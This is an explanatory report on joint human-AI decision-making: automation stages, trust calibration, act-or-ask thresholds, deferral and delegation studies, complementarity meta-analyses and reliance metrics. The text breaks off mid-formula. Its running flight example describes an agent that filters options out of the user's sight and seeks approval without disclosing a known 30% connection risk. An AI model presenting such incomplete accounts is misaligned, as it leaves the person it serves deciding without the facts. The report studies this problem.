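# Joint decision-making by people and AI agents: interaction, trust, and simulating plans before acting

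## What it means for a person and an AI agent to share a decision

A person and an AI agent share a decision when both contribute to it, whether by proposing, judging, choosing or acting. In this report, an AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, booking a ticket or running code, to reach a goal. Research on shared decisions grew out of studies of automation, in which pilots worked with autopilots and plant operators with control systems. It now includes agents that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

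*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) uses an invented scenario to show how an approval can go wrong. A traveller asks an agent to arrange a trip through several cities. The agent proposes only one option, a cheap flight with a one-hour connection, and asks her to approve it. She sees that the flight is available and costs less than the alternatives, and she agrees. The request did not mention that the short connection carries a 30% risk of delay, or that a later flight with a longer layover would have removed that risk for $50 more.

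She had to approve the ticket purchase, so in one sense the decision was hers. But the agent had already chosen which flights to consider, which to reject and which one to show her.

### Four stages of one decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

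| Stage | In the flight example | If the traveller does most of it | If the agent does most of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Finding flights, fares and connection times | She searches the airlines' sites | The agent searches and filters out of her sight |
| Analysing | Working out what a one-hour connection means for the rest of the trip | She looks up how often the first flight runs late | The agent ranks the flights and shows her the top one |
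| Choosing | Settling on an itinerary | She picks from a full list | The agent picks, and she can object |
| Acting | Paying for the ticket | She enters her card details | The agent pays with a stored card |

Many arrangements lie between the two right-hand columns. At the choosing stage, the agent can list every flight it found, narrow the list to a handful, propose one and wait for a yes, book one unless the traveller objects within an hour, or book one and tell her afterwards. Researchers have long ranked such arrangements by how much authority the machine has. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) call a ten-level scale of automation the canonical example, and add that authority can also vary from stage to stage.

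An agent can have more autonomy at one stage of a decision than at another. A traveller with strong views about airports might let the agent do all the searching but make the choice herself, while a company's travel desk might pick every itinerary by hand and let the agent pay. So no single level describes how autonomous an agent is, and a product that keeps its user "in control" may do so at only one stage.

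In the flight example, the traveller's control is at the choosing stage, and even there it is limited. She can refuse, but the earlier stages left her only one flight to choose from. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as it does here. Instead of comparing flights, she judges a comparison that she did not make and cannot see, which is quite possibly harder.

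### Trust, reliance and doing better together

Whether she says yes depends partly on trust. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, whether that is following the agent, checking it or overriding it.

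Over-reliance means following the agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding or ignoring it when it is right. Lee and See give cases of both, under the older names "misuse" and "disuse". When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits.

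Lee and See argue that trust in a machine is an attitude and should be defined separately from behaviour, though some definitions combine the two. In the account they adopt from social psychology, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Once the attitude has formed, workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of switching the automation on can each keep behaviour from matching trust. If "trust" also meant the behaviour, a researcher could not tell an operator who doubts the machine from one who is too busy to use it.

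In the flight example, a traveller who has little trust in the agent may still rely on it, approving its proposal because she is about to board a train and has a minute to spare. Another traveller may think the agent excellent but book for herself because she knows the route and booking takes her two minutes. *Trust Us*, a paper on the most cited definitions of trust, sets out a simple model in which a person weighs their attitude of trust against perceived risk before forming an intention to rely. Under that model, a traveller whose opinion of the agent stays the same could accept a tight connection on a weekend away but refuse it on the way to a funeral.

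A record of approvals is therefore weak evidence about trust, and a company that raises its users' trust has not necessarily improved their decisions. For Mirsky and colleagues, the goal is appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Lee and See describe the same goal in terms of attitude, calling trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds this capability and distrust as trust that falls short of it. They also consider the specificity of trust, meaning how far a person distinguishes between the functions of one system. Specificity matters a good deal with an agent that works at all four stages, since the traveller may have good reason to trust its fare searches but no reason to trust its judgement of connections.

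Over-reliance is easy to define when a case has a right answer, such as a diagnosis that a later test confirms or refutes. It is harder to define for the cheap flight. Even with a 30% risk of delay, the trip will usually work out, and the traveller's approval will then look sensible. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether she relied on the agent too much. A fair judgment has to consider what she could have known about the risk and how serious a missed connection would have been for her.

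Complementarity is the further condition that the person and the agent together do better than either would alone. Suppose that over 100 trips the agent alone would pick a sound itinerary 90 times, the traveller alone 80 times, and the two together 86 times. The agent has helped her, but there is no complementarity, because she overrode more good proposals than bad ones and would have done better to accept all of its proposals. The pair can do better than either alone only if each contributes something the other lacks and the traveller can tell when to defer. Each has something to contribute in the flight example, since the agent can compare more fares than she has patience for, and she knows about a wedding that evening which she never mentioned to it.

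### When the adviser becomes an agent

In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier guidelines for intelligent interfaces dealt mainly with bounded tasks such as search and recommendations. Current agents pursue a goal across many steps, use outside tools, act without a new instruction each time and hand parts of the work to other agents. From their review of 106 papers, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the division of control between person and agent should change during a task, depending on its phase and risk. A film recommender has little need for this because the exchange ends when the person picks a film.

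With an agent, early steps limit later ones. Once the traveller has approved the flight, her arrival time is fixed, and the hotel, the onward train and the first meeting all have to fit around it. The agent may then ask her about each of these in turn. Each proposal and approval can be reasonable given the previous step, even though the whole trip depends on a connection that nobody examined. He and Lim describe how early decisions cascade into later outcomes in ways that people find hard to anticipate. The natural way to score an adviser is to count correct answers case by case, which would miss this problem.

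Some actions cannot be undone. A person who receives bad advice can reconsider before following it, but an agent that also carries out the action can remove that chance. An agent can read a hundred fares without committing the user to anything, but it may be unable to reverse the purchase of a non-refundable ticket or recall an email to a client. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant managing a busy week, which may be allowed to move a routine appointment without asking but not to cancel an important meeting. They note that people seldom spell out such limits. A user may authorise an agent to gather information and assume that the consequential choices remain theirs. Asking about every action does not solve the problem, because constant requests make the assistant less useful and wear down the user's attention.

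The person also sees only part of the work. He and Lim stress that an agent can search a whole tree of possible action sequences before it proposes one, while its human partner sees only a single path. Asking for approval under these conditions assumes that the person can give a sound answer with hardly any context. Mirsky and colleagues similarly argue that handing a problem up to a human achieves little if that human lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. The agent need not show everything, though, because it saves effort by sparing its user from following each step. Zhu and colleagues found that too much explanation makes people less efficient, while too little erodes their trust. The remaining problem is to work out which parts of the hidden work bear on the choice.

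Agents of this kind reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Meta describes Muse as proactively helping people meet their goals (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). By late October, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Muse had more than 10 million users, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). This plan matters for trust in Lee and See's sense because a traveller who trusts the agent expects it to serve her goals, and the fee gives Meta an interest in what she buys.

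OpenAI's rival product, Dots, also appeared in September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) described each Dot at launch as having its own cloud computer and browser, continuing to work after the user leaves, and asking for approval before sensitive actions. In December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can make purchases through any accounts the user connects, and that OpenAI now routes different tasks to different underlying models to save computing power. This makes it harder for users to judge how much to trust a Dot, because a good experience on Monday may have come from a different model than the one that books their flight on Tuesday.

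The approval step is older than these products. In July 2025, OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that its agent would request permission before "actions of consequence". Someone has to decide beforehand which actions count as consequential or sensitive, and that choice determines which actions the user is asked to approve.

### Planning, simulating and revising

He and Lim propose letting the traveller see where each option leads before she answers, an approach they call simulation-in-the-loop. The agent presents several possible continuations of the trip, each with its likely risks and costs, instead of asking her to approve a single flight. She can then weigh the price of the later flight against the risk of the tight connection. She might also notice something that neither she nor the agent had raised, such as a flight into a different airport.

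This is one form of a more general cycle. The agent drafts a plan, and a simulator predicts what would happen if it were carried out. The simulator can be anything that predicts the results of an action, such as a test copy of a booking system, a statistical model of flight delays, or a language model prompted to predict the outcome. One simulated run of the whole plan is called a rollout. A plan may need many rollouts, because the first flight arrives on time in some and late in others. The agent or the person then changes the plan based on the results, and the simulator runs again. This cycle is called a closed loop because the results feed back into the plan. It can run entirely inside the agent, with the person seeing only the final version, or it can pause so that the person can compare the alternatives and steer the revision.

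He and Lim support their case with arguments and examples but ran no experiment. They concede that a language model asked to predict the future may invent details, leave out important dependencies or be too optimistic. An experiment on the cycle would need to test whether people make better decisions when they see a plan's simulated consequences and can send it back for changes than when they approve one step at a time. Showing that plans improve when the agent simulates alone would not be enough, because the traveller still has to understand the forecast, judge how far to believe it, and notice important omissions, such as the wedding.

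## Who decides what: recommendation, delegation and deferral

The agent can share the decision with the traveller in other ways than asking her to approve a flight. It could recommend several flights and let her choose. She could delegate cases she chooses to the agent, such as every booking under $200. The agent could also book by default and defer to her when it is likely to be wrong. In a looser arrangement, which researchers call mixed initiative, either of them can step in at any point. For example, she can take over a search halfway through, and the agent can interrupt to warn her that a fare is about to expire.

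Recommendation, delegation and deferral differ in who has to work out whose judgement is better, and when. A traveller who receives recommendations does this for each flight, after seeing the agent's answer. If she delegates, she has to do it before seeing any answer. Under deferral, the agent has to do it, so it needs some estimate of how good her judgement is.

### When an agent should act, ask or do nothing

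In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) derived a rule for an agent that is unsure what its user wants. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned the email a user had just opened and could bring up the calendar and draft an appointment. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and LookOut had to decide what to do based on that probability.

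Call the probability *p*. The user either has the goal or does not, and the agent either acts or does nothing, which makes four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, *u*, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. The expected utility of acting is

*p* × u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, no goal)

and the expected utility of doing nothing is

*p* × u(nothing, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(nothing, no goal).

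The agent should act when the first sum is larger. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user has the goal, which is u(act, goal) − u(nothing, goal). Let *C* be the cost of acting when the user does not, which is u(nothing, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Acting is then better when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Horvitz calls this threshold *p\**. He then adds asking as a further option, with two utilities of its own. Some invented numbers show how it works:

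| | User wants an appointment | User does not want one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent acts | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Without the middle row, *B* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.9, so the agent should act when *p* is above 0.9/1.5, or 60%. With the middle row, the same comparison applies to each neighbouring pair of options. Asking instead of doing nothing gains 0.5 if the user wants the appointment and loses 0.2 if not, so asking is better when *p* is above 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Acting instead of asking gains 0.1 if the user wants the appointment and loses 0.7 if not, so acting is better when *p* is above 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. The agent should do nothing below 29%, ask between 29% and 87.5%, and act above 87.5%.

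The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, while inaction does more harm when the user is rushed, which lowers it. Questions can be disruptive too. Suppose the user is giving a presentation, which lowers the utilities of asking to 0.7 and 0.5. Asking is then better than doing nothing only at probabilities above 62.5%, but acting is already better than asking above about 57%. Asking is therefore never the best choice, and the agent returns to the single threshold of 60%.

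Irreversible actions, by contrast, favour asking. Suppose a non-refundable ticket costs $400, which the traveller would lose if she did not want it, and having the agent book a ticket she does want saves her $20 worth of time. If the agent cannot ask, booking beats doing nothing only when the probability that she wants the ticket is above 400/420, about 95%. If it can ask, and a question takes $2 worth of her attention, asking beats doing nothing above 10%, and booking beats asking only above 99.5%. An agent following the rule would ask about nearly every such purchase, though the attention each question takes may not stay at $2 worth once permission prompts pile up.

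The rule needs accurate inputs to work well. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. A harder problem for present-day agents is that *p* measures only whether the user has a goal, and an agent can be right about the goal and still choose a bad action. The traveller in He and Lim's scenario wanted a cheap flight, and an agent could be 99% sure of this and still book her the one-hour connection. To avoid this, the agent would have to predict the chance of a missed connection and include it in the utility of acting.

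Horvitz's other principles make the choice between acting and holding back less all-or-nothing. One is to do less, but correctly, when uncertainty is high. If LookOut could not identify a day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Another is to limit the disruption caused by wrong guesses, so when a user ignored one of LookOut's questions, the program apologised and disappeared.

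Agents now have more options than LookOut had. Mirsky and colleagues list acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control, and note that the agent has to allow for slow replies and actions already under way. Experiments on agents that take the initiative are small. *Adaptive Agents for Mixed-Initiative Human-AI Collaborations* (Natarajan, 2025) describes a navigation task in which a person steered an agent toward a goal. Neither could see the whole map, and the agent could stop or take control to find a safer or shorter path. In a study of 30 people, these interventions improved the team's performance, most when the agent took control, though people differed on which kind they liked. In a second study, with 28 people, an agent that continually updated its estimate of how far each user relied on it did better than the baseline methods.

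However, people may not want to keep working with an agent even if it makes good decisions. Jeong (2021), in *Leveraging Social Interactions in Human-Agent Decision-making*, describes an earlier design study in which people lost trust in a robot that did not express its priorities or negotiate. One participant thought the robot was making the better decisions but still would not want to work with it again, because they believed it ignored their thoughts.

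### When a model should hand over a case

Horvitz's rule deals with uncertainty about what the user wants. Other machine learning researchers take the goal as given, such as a correct diagnosis, and study whether the model or a person should decide each case. In the older approach, rejection learning, a model can decline a case for a fixed penalty, so it declines the cases it is not confident about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that this ignores how well the person who takes over will decide. They imagine a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma and so passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Their alternative, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty with the loss from the doctor's decision.

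Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule for the case where all mistakes are equally bad. Let *x* stand for everything the model can observe about a case. The model should hand the case over when

P(person is right, given *x*) ≥ P(model's best answer is right, given *x*).

Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty for consulting the person, *c*(*x*), measured in units of one mistake. Subtracting it from the left-hand side of the rule accounts for the person's time. Suppose a model's best answer for a scan has a 70% chance of being right, and a radiologist is right on 80% of scans like it. Handing the scan to her is then worthwhile if the penalty for using her time is less than a tenth of a mistake. If a wrong reading costs $1,000, her time must cost less than $100.

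The deferral rule also affects how to train the model. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases and a simple model that cannot fit both. The expert is perfect on the larger group. Training the model alone to reduce its average error may leave it inaccurate on both groups, but training it together with the deferral rule allows it to be fitted to the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one. The best model for a particular expert may therefore perform only moderately well when tested alone.

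All of this assumes that someone knows how accurate the person is on each kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag assume a set of past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's decision. Madras and colleagues treat the person as a fixed black box. They tested their method with simulated decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain and evaluate. They suggest that data pooled from many people could stand in for one person's record, since people tend to make similar errors. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces later extensions in which the model chooses among several experts and would have to estimate the accuracy of each.

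A hospital might have such records, but a personal assistant mostly will not. A traveller books perhaps a dozen flights a year, and few of those choices can be marked right or wrong. The assumption that the person stays the same is also doubtful, since a radiologist who receives only the difficult scans may tire sooner or get worse at reading ordinary ones. The rule also uses the person's average accuracy across cases that the model cannot tell apart, so it cannot identify the one flight about which the traveller has information the model lacks.

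### People as delegators

The alternative is to let the person decide which cases to hand over. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019; published in *Information Systems Research* in 2022) compared the two directions of delegation in a set of experiments. The task was to label 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten labels for each. The first study had 449 online workers as participants, and the AI was an image classifier from Google.

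People working alone classified 72% of the images correctly, and the AI alone classified 77% correctly. People who could delegate any image to the AI reached 74%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working alone and was worse than delegating everything. When the AI delegated images to people, accuracy rose to 87%. This was close to the 90% they would have reached if every image that either the person or the AI could classify had gone to the right one. Only three of the 146 pairings did worse than the AI alone.

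The AI's handover rule was simpler than the one in Mozannar and Sontag's paper. It handed an image to a person whenever its confidence fell below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, without considering which images people found hard. The rule worked because the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. Based on its confidence scores, it was expected to get about 77 of the 100 images right, and it did. An AI whose scores overstated its accuracy would keep cases that it should hand over.

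A second study, with 453 people, tested why the human delegators did so poorly. The experimenters advised one group to delegate every image they were not certain about. For another group, they sent those images to the AI automatically. Delegation rose from 13% of images to about 34% in both groups, but accuracy rose only from 75% to 77% with the advice and to 78% with automatic delegation, roughly the level of the AI alone. Reluctance to use the AI was therefore not the main obstacle.

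Fügener and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of metaknowledge, or knowledge of what one knows. Participants did have some metaknowledge, since among the images they kept for themselves, they got 87% right when they felt certain and 43% when they felt least certain. They also followed their own sense of difficulty consistently, but on the 41 hardest images, where delegation mattered most, their average certainty bore almost no relation to how hard the image was. In a later study, showing people the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image did not improve their delegation.

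The 87% figure calls for some caution because nobody worked under that arrangement. The participants classified all 100 images without knowing that the AI would hand over any of them, and the experimenters combined the two sets of answers afterwards. People who receive only the images that were too hard for an AI might try harder or give up. The advantage remained when the experimenters blurred the images to make them harder. The AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people working alone reached 48%, but the best handover threshold still gave an accuracy nine points above the AI's.

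### Whether the pair beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that covers many tasks. It includes 74 papers, selected from 5,126 search results, which reported 106 experiments between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to measure how well the person performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

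On average, the pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). There was therefore no complementarity on average, and by the experimenters' measures, giving the whole job to the better partner would have worked better. Results varied widely between experiments, and two factors partly explained the variation.

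The first was the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, since the person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts.

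Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. The pair outperformed both partners when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%.

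In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it are not. Fügener's results fit this, since his participants judged their own ability poorly on the images they found hardest. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that complementarity is well documented when a statistical procedure combines independent human and AI judgements. Human and AI judgements therefore often have something to add to each other, but much of it seems to be lost when a person has to combine them.

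Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on. The overall result also does not show that people should leave the process. Vaccaro and colleagues note that most experiments measured overall accuracy, and that a person who catches a few rare but very serious errors may be worth keeping even if average accuracy falls.

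### Does the result hold for newer AI?

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and the result may already have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. One could reasonably have expected large language models to make better partners, because they can discuss a problem and take instructions.

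On average they have not, at least in the published experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review in October 2026, covering only generative AI. The new set of studies barely overlaps with the old one, and AI agents searched for the studies, screened them and extracted the data.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
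| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that things have got worse. The confidence intervals overlap, the tasks differ, and the second figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The second figure also comes from just 54 experiments, because most researchers still do not test the AI alone. The automated pipeline may have made mistakes too, and it was checked on samples of only 30 papers per stage. Still, both figures are negative and come from nearly separate bodies of research, so it is hard to dismiss the 2024 result as a product of old technology.

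Even the 2026 analysis covers older models than the ones people now use, because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers. This probably makes the problem look smaller than it is for tasks with a right answer. As AI improves, it alone outperforms people on more tasks, and the 2024 analysis found that giving a person the final say on tasks like these lowered the score.

In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better, even by the stricter comparison, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that comparing average scores with and without AI cannot explain why a pair does well, and proposes a statistical model of joint performance instead.

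The kind of task studied in the 2024 analysis probably limits how well its findings apply to a trip-planning agent more than the age of the AI does. About 85% of the effect sizes came from choices among fixed options, while planning a trip involves a sequence of linked bookings. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, and planning a trip that depends on the traveller's private plans is arguably such a task.

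## Measuring trust and reliance

A pair's overall accuracy does not show what went wrong between the person and the AI. Suppose two people each score 80% alone and 84% with help from an AI that scores 90% alone. One may never give up a correct answer but ignore most of the AI's corrections. The other may accept more of the corrections but also give up most of their correct answers when the AI is wrong. The first person needs a reason to listen to the AI more, while the second needs a way to spot its mistakes.

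Researchers mostly use tasks with a known right answer to tell such cases apart, because deference on questions without one has to be tested differently.

### Recording an answer before and after the advice

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure from research on human advisers. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers need the first answer because people often reach the same answer as the AI on their own. If someone has already decided that a hotel review is fake and the AI agrees, their final answer of "fake" doesn't show whether they relied on the AI.

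Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. This gives two rates:

- The *switch rate* is the share of cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer, among those where only the AI was right.
- The *keep rate* is the share of cases in which the person stays with their own answer, among those where only the person was right.

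Schemmer and colleagues measure how often people who start out wrong switch to correct AI advice ("relative AI reliance") and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong ("relative self-reliance"). A low switch rate means under-reliance, and a low keep rate means over-reliance. The terms are not settled, though. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, shows that taking correct advice after starting out wrong is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

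In Schemmer's experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their switch rate was 30% and their keep rate was 72%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its advice, the switch rate rose to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the keep rate changed little, to 69%.

Participants were reluctant to change their minds, but the experiment's design may explain part of this. Although the AI was 86% accurate on reviews in general, the experimenters chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of those shown. They also acknowledge that giving a first answer may have anchored participants to it.

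A change to the advice can improve one rate and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to a higher switch rate than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but a lower keep rate than no explanation. A single score can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

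### When the pair beats the AI alone

The two rates also determine whether the person adds anything to the AI. Let *h* be the share of all cases that only the person gets right at first, and *a* the share that only the AI gets right. Compare the pair with someone who accepts all the advice. The pair gains whenever the person rightly keeps their own answer, which happens in keep rate × *h* of all cases. It loses whenever the person wrongly rejects the AI's answer, which happens in (1 − switch rate) × *a* of all cases. If nothing changes where the person and the AI agree, the pair beats the AI when

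keep rate × *h* > (1 − switch rate) × *a*.

If a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then only the person is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases and only the AI is right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. If the person keeps half of their correct answers when the AI is wrong, they gain 4 percentage points over the AI alone. To be more accurate than the AI overall, they must lose less than that by rejecting its corrections, so they must reject less than 4/18, or about 22%, of them and accept more than about 78%. If they kept all of their correct answers, they would still have to accept more than about 56% of the AI's corrections.

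The participants in Schemmer's experiment were far from this. If the person in the example had the rates measured with explanations, 39% and 69%, the pair would score about 85%. That is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues found on average in their meta-analysis.

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because some cases are hard for everyone. Shared errors reduce *h* and *a* by the same amount, which is a larger proportional drop for the smaller one. If *h* fell to 4% and *a* to 14%, a person who kept half of their correct answers would have to accept about 86% of the AI's corrections.

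Outside the laboratory, the advice is often on the screen from the start, so there is no unaided first answer to record. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for yes/no decisions, one can still work out the range of accuracy people could reach from the AI's accuracy and the share of its advice they follow. An AI that is 90% accurate gives 10 wrong answers in 100. Someone who rejects 20 answers can at best correct those 10 while overturning 10 right ones, which leaves them at 90%. Anyone who follows less than 80% of the advice will therefore do worse than the AI. Following more of it makes a better result possible but does not guarantee one. For example, a person who rejects 10 answers at random would score only 82% on average.

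### Too much advice, or the wrong advice

All of these measures judge reliance by how each case turned out. This can mislead because luck also affects the outcome, as it does when a traveller books the cheap flight and makes or misses her connection. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the answer more likely to do well.

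Guo and colleagues distinguish *reliance loss*, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, from *discrimination loss*, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. They calculate the best score anyone could reach while siding with the AI exactly as often as the real person did. Reliance loss is the gap between the ideal score and this one, and discrimination loss is the gap between this one and the person's actual score.

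An invented example shows the difference. Over 100 trips, a traveller and her agent agree on 60 itineraries, all of which are good. They disagree on the other 40, and exactly one of them is right each time. Twenty of these disagreements are about fares, and the agent is right in 18. The other 20 are about her private plans, and she is right in 16. Always following the agent gives 60 + 18 + 4 = 82 good trips, and always following her own judgement gives 78. The ideal decision-maker sides with the agent on fares and with the traveller on plans, which gives 94.

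| What the traveller does in the 40 disagreements | Sound trips, on average | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always sides with the agent | 82 | 12 | 0 |
| Sides with it in 20, chosen at random | 80 | 0 | 14 |
| Sides with it in 30, chosen at random | 81 | 6 | 7 |

A traveller who sides with the agent in a random 20 cases relies on it as often as she should, but has the worst score in the table. She needs to notice which disagreements are about fares, so telling her to trust the agent more or less would not fix her score.

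Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the ideal score and the better of the two fixed policies, here 12 trips, to compare different tasks. They applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did side with the AI too often, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

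In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would hardly have beaten it. So the participants could not have shown much complementarity, however well they chose.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, than those who saw the case and the advice together. Recording a first answer, as Schemmer's procedure does, therefore seems to change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

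The ideal score is hard to estimate when nearly every case is different, as with LSAT questions. Guo and colleagues used an upper bound for their main results, which probably makes people look worse at telling cases apart than they are, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. Their method also assumes that the final decision is a choice between two existing answers, so it doesn't cover a traveller who reacts to the agent's proposal by thinking of a third flight.

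### Asking people about their trust

Unlike these measures, questionnaires record what people think of the AI, but the answers predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

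In Schemmer's experiment, people who reported more trust had a higher switch rate and a lower keep rate. Both effects were small, but they suggest that raising trust overall would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

A questionnaire given once, at the end, also can't show how trust changes during a task. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had 222 people rate their trust in a robot from 1 to 7 after every step of a task. Each person watched videos of the robot clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, they could let it continue or move the object themselves. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with larger drops when trust had been high. In later experiments with the same task, a success raised trust more if it came early.

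### A robot that plans around trust

Chen and colleagues used these ratings to build a robot that takes trust into account. The robot cannot observe a person's trust directly, so it estimates it from what the person does. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when part of the situation, here the person's trust, is hidden. This requires one model of how trust changes and another of how it affects behaviour.

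In the first model, trust after each step depends on trust before it and on what happened:

new trust = *α* × old trust + *β* + random variation,

where *α* and *β* take different values for each outcome, such as lifting the can or dropping a bottle. In the second model, trust determines *b*, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a given object. The person then weighs the points at stake:

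P(person lets the robot continue) = S(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure).

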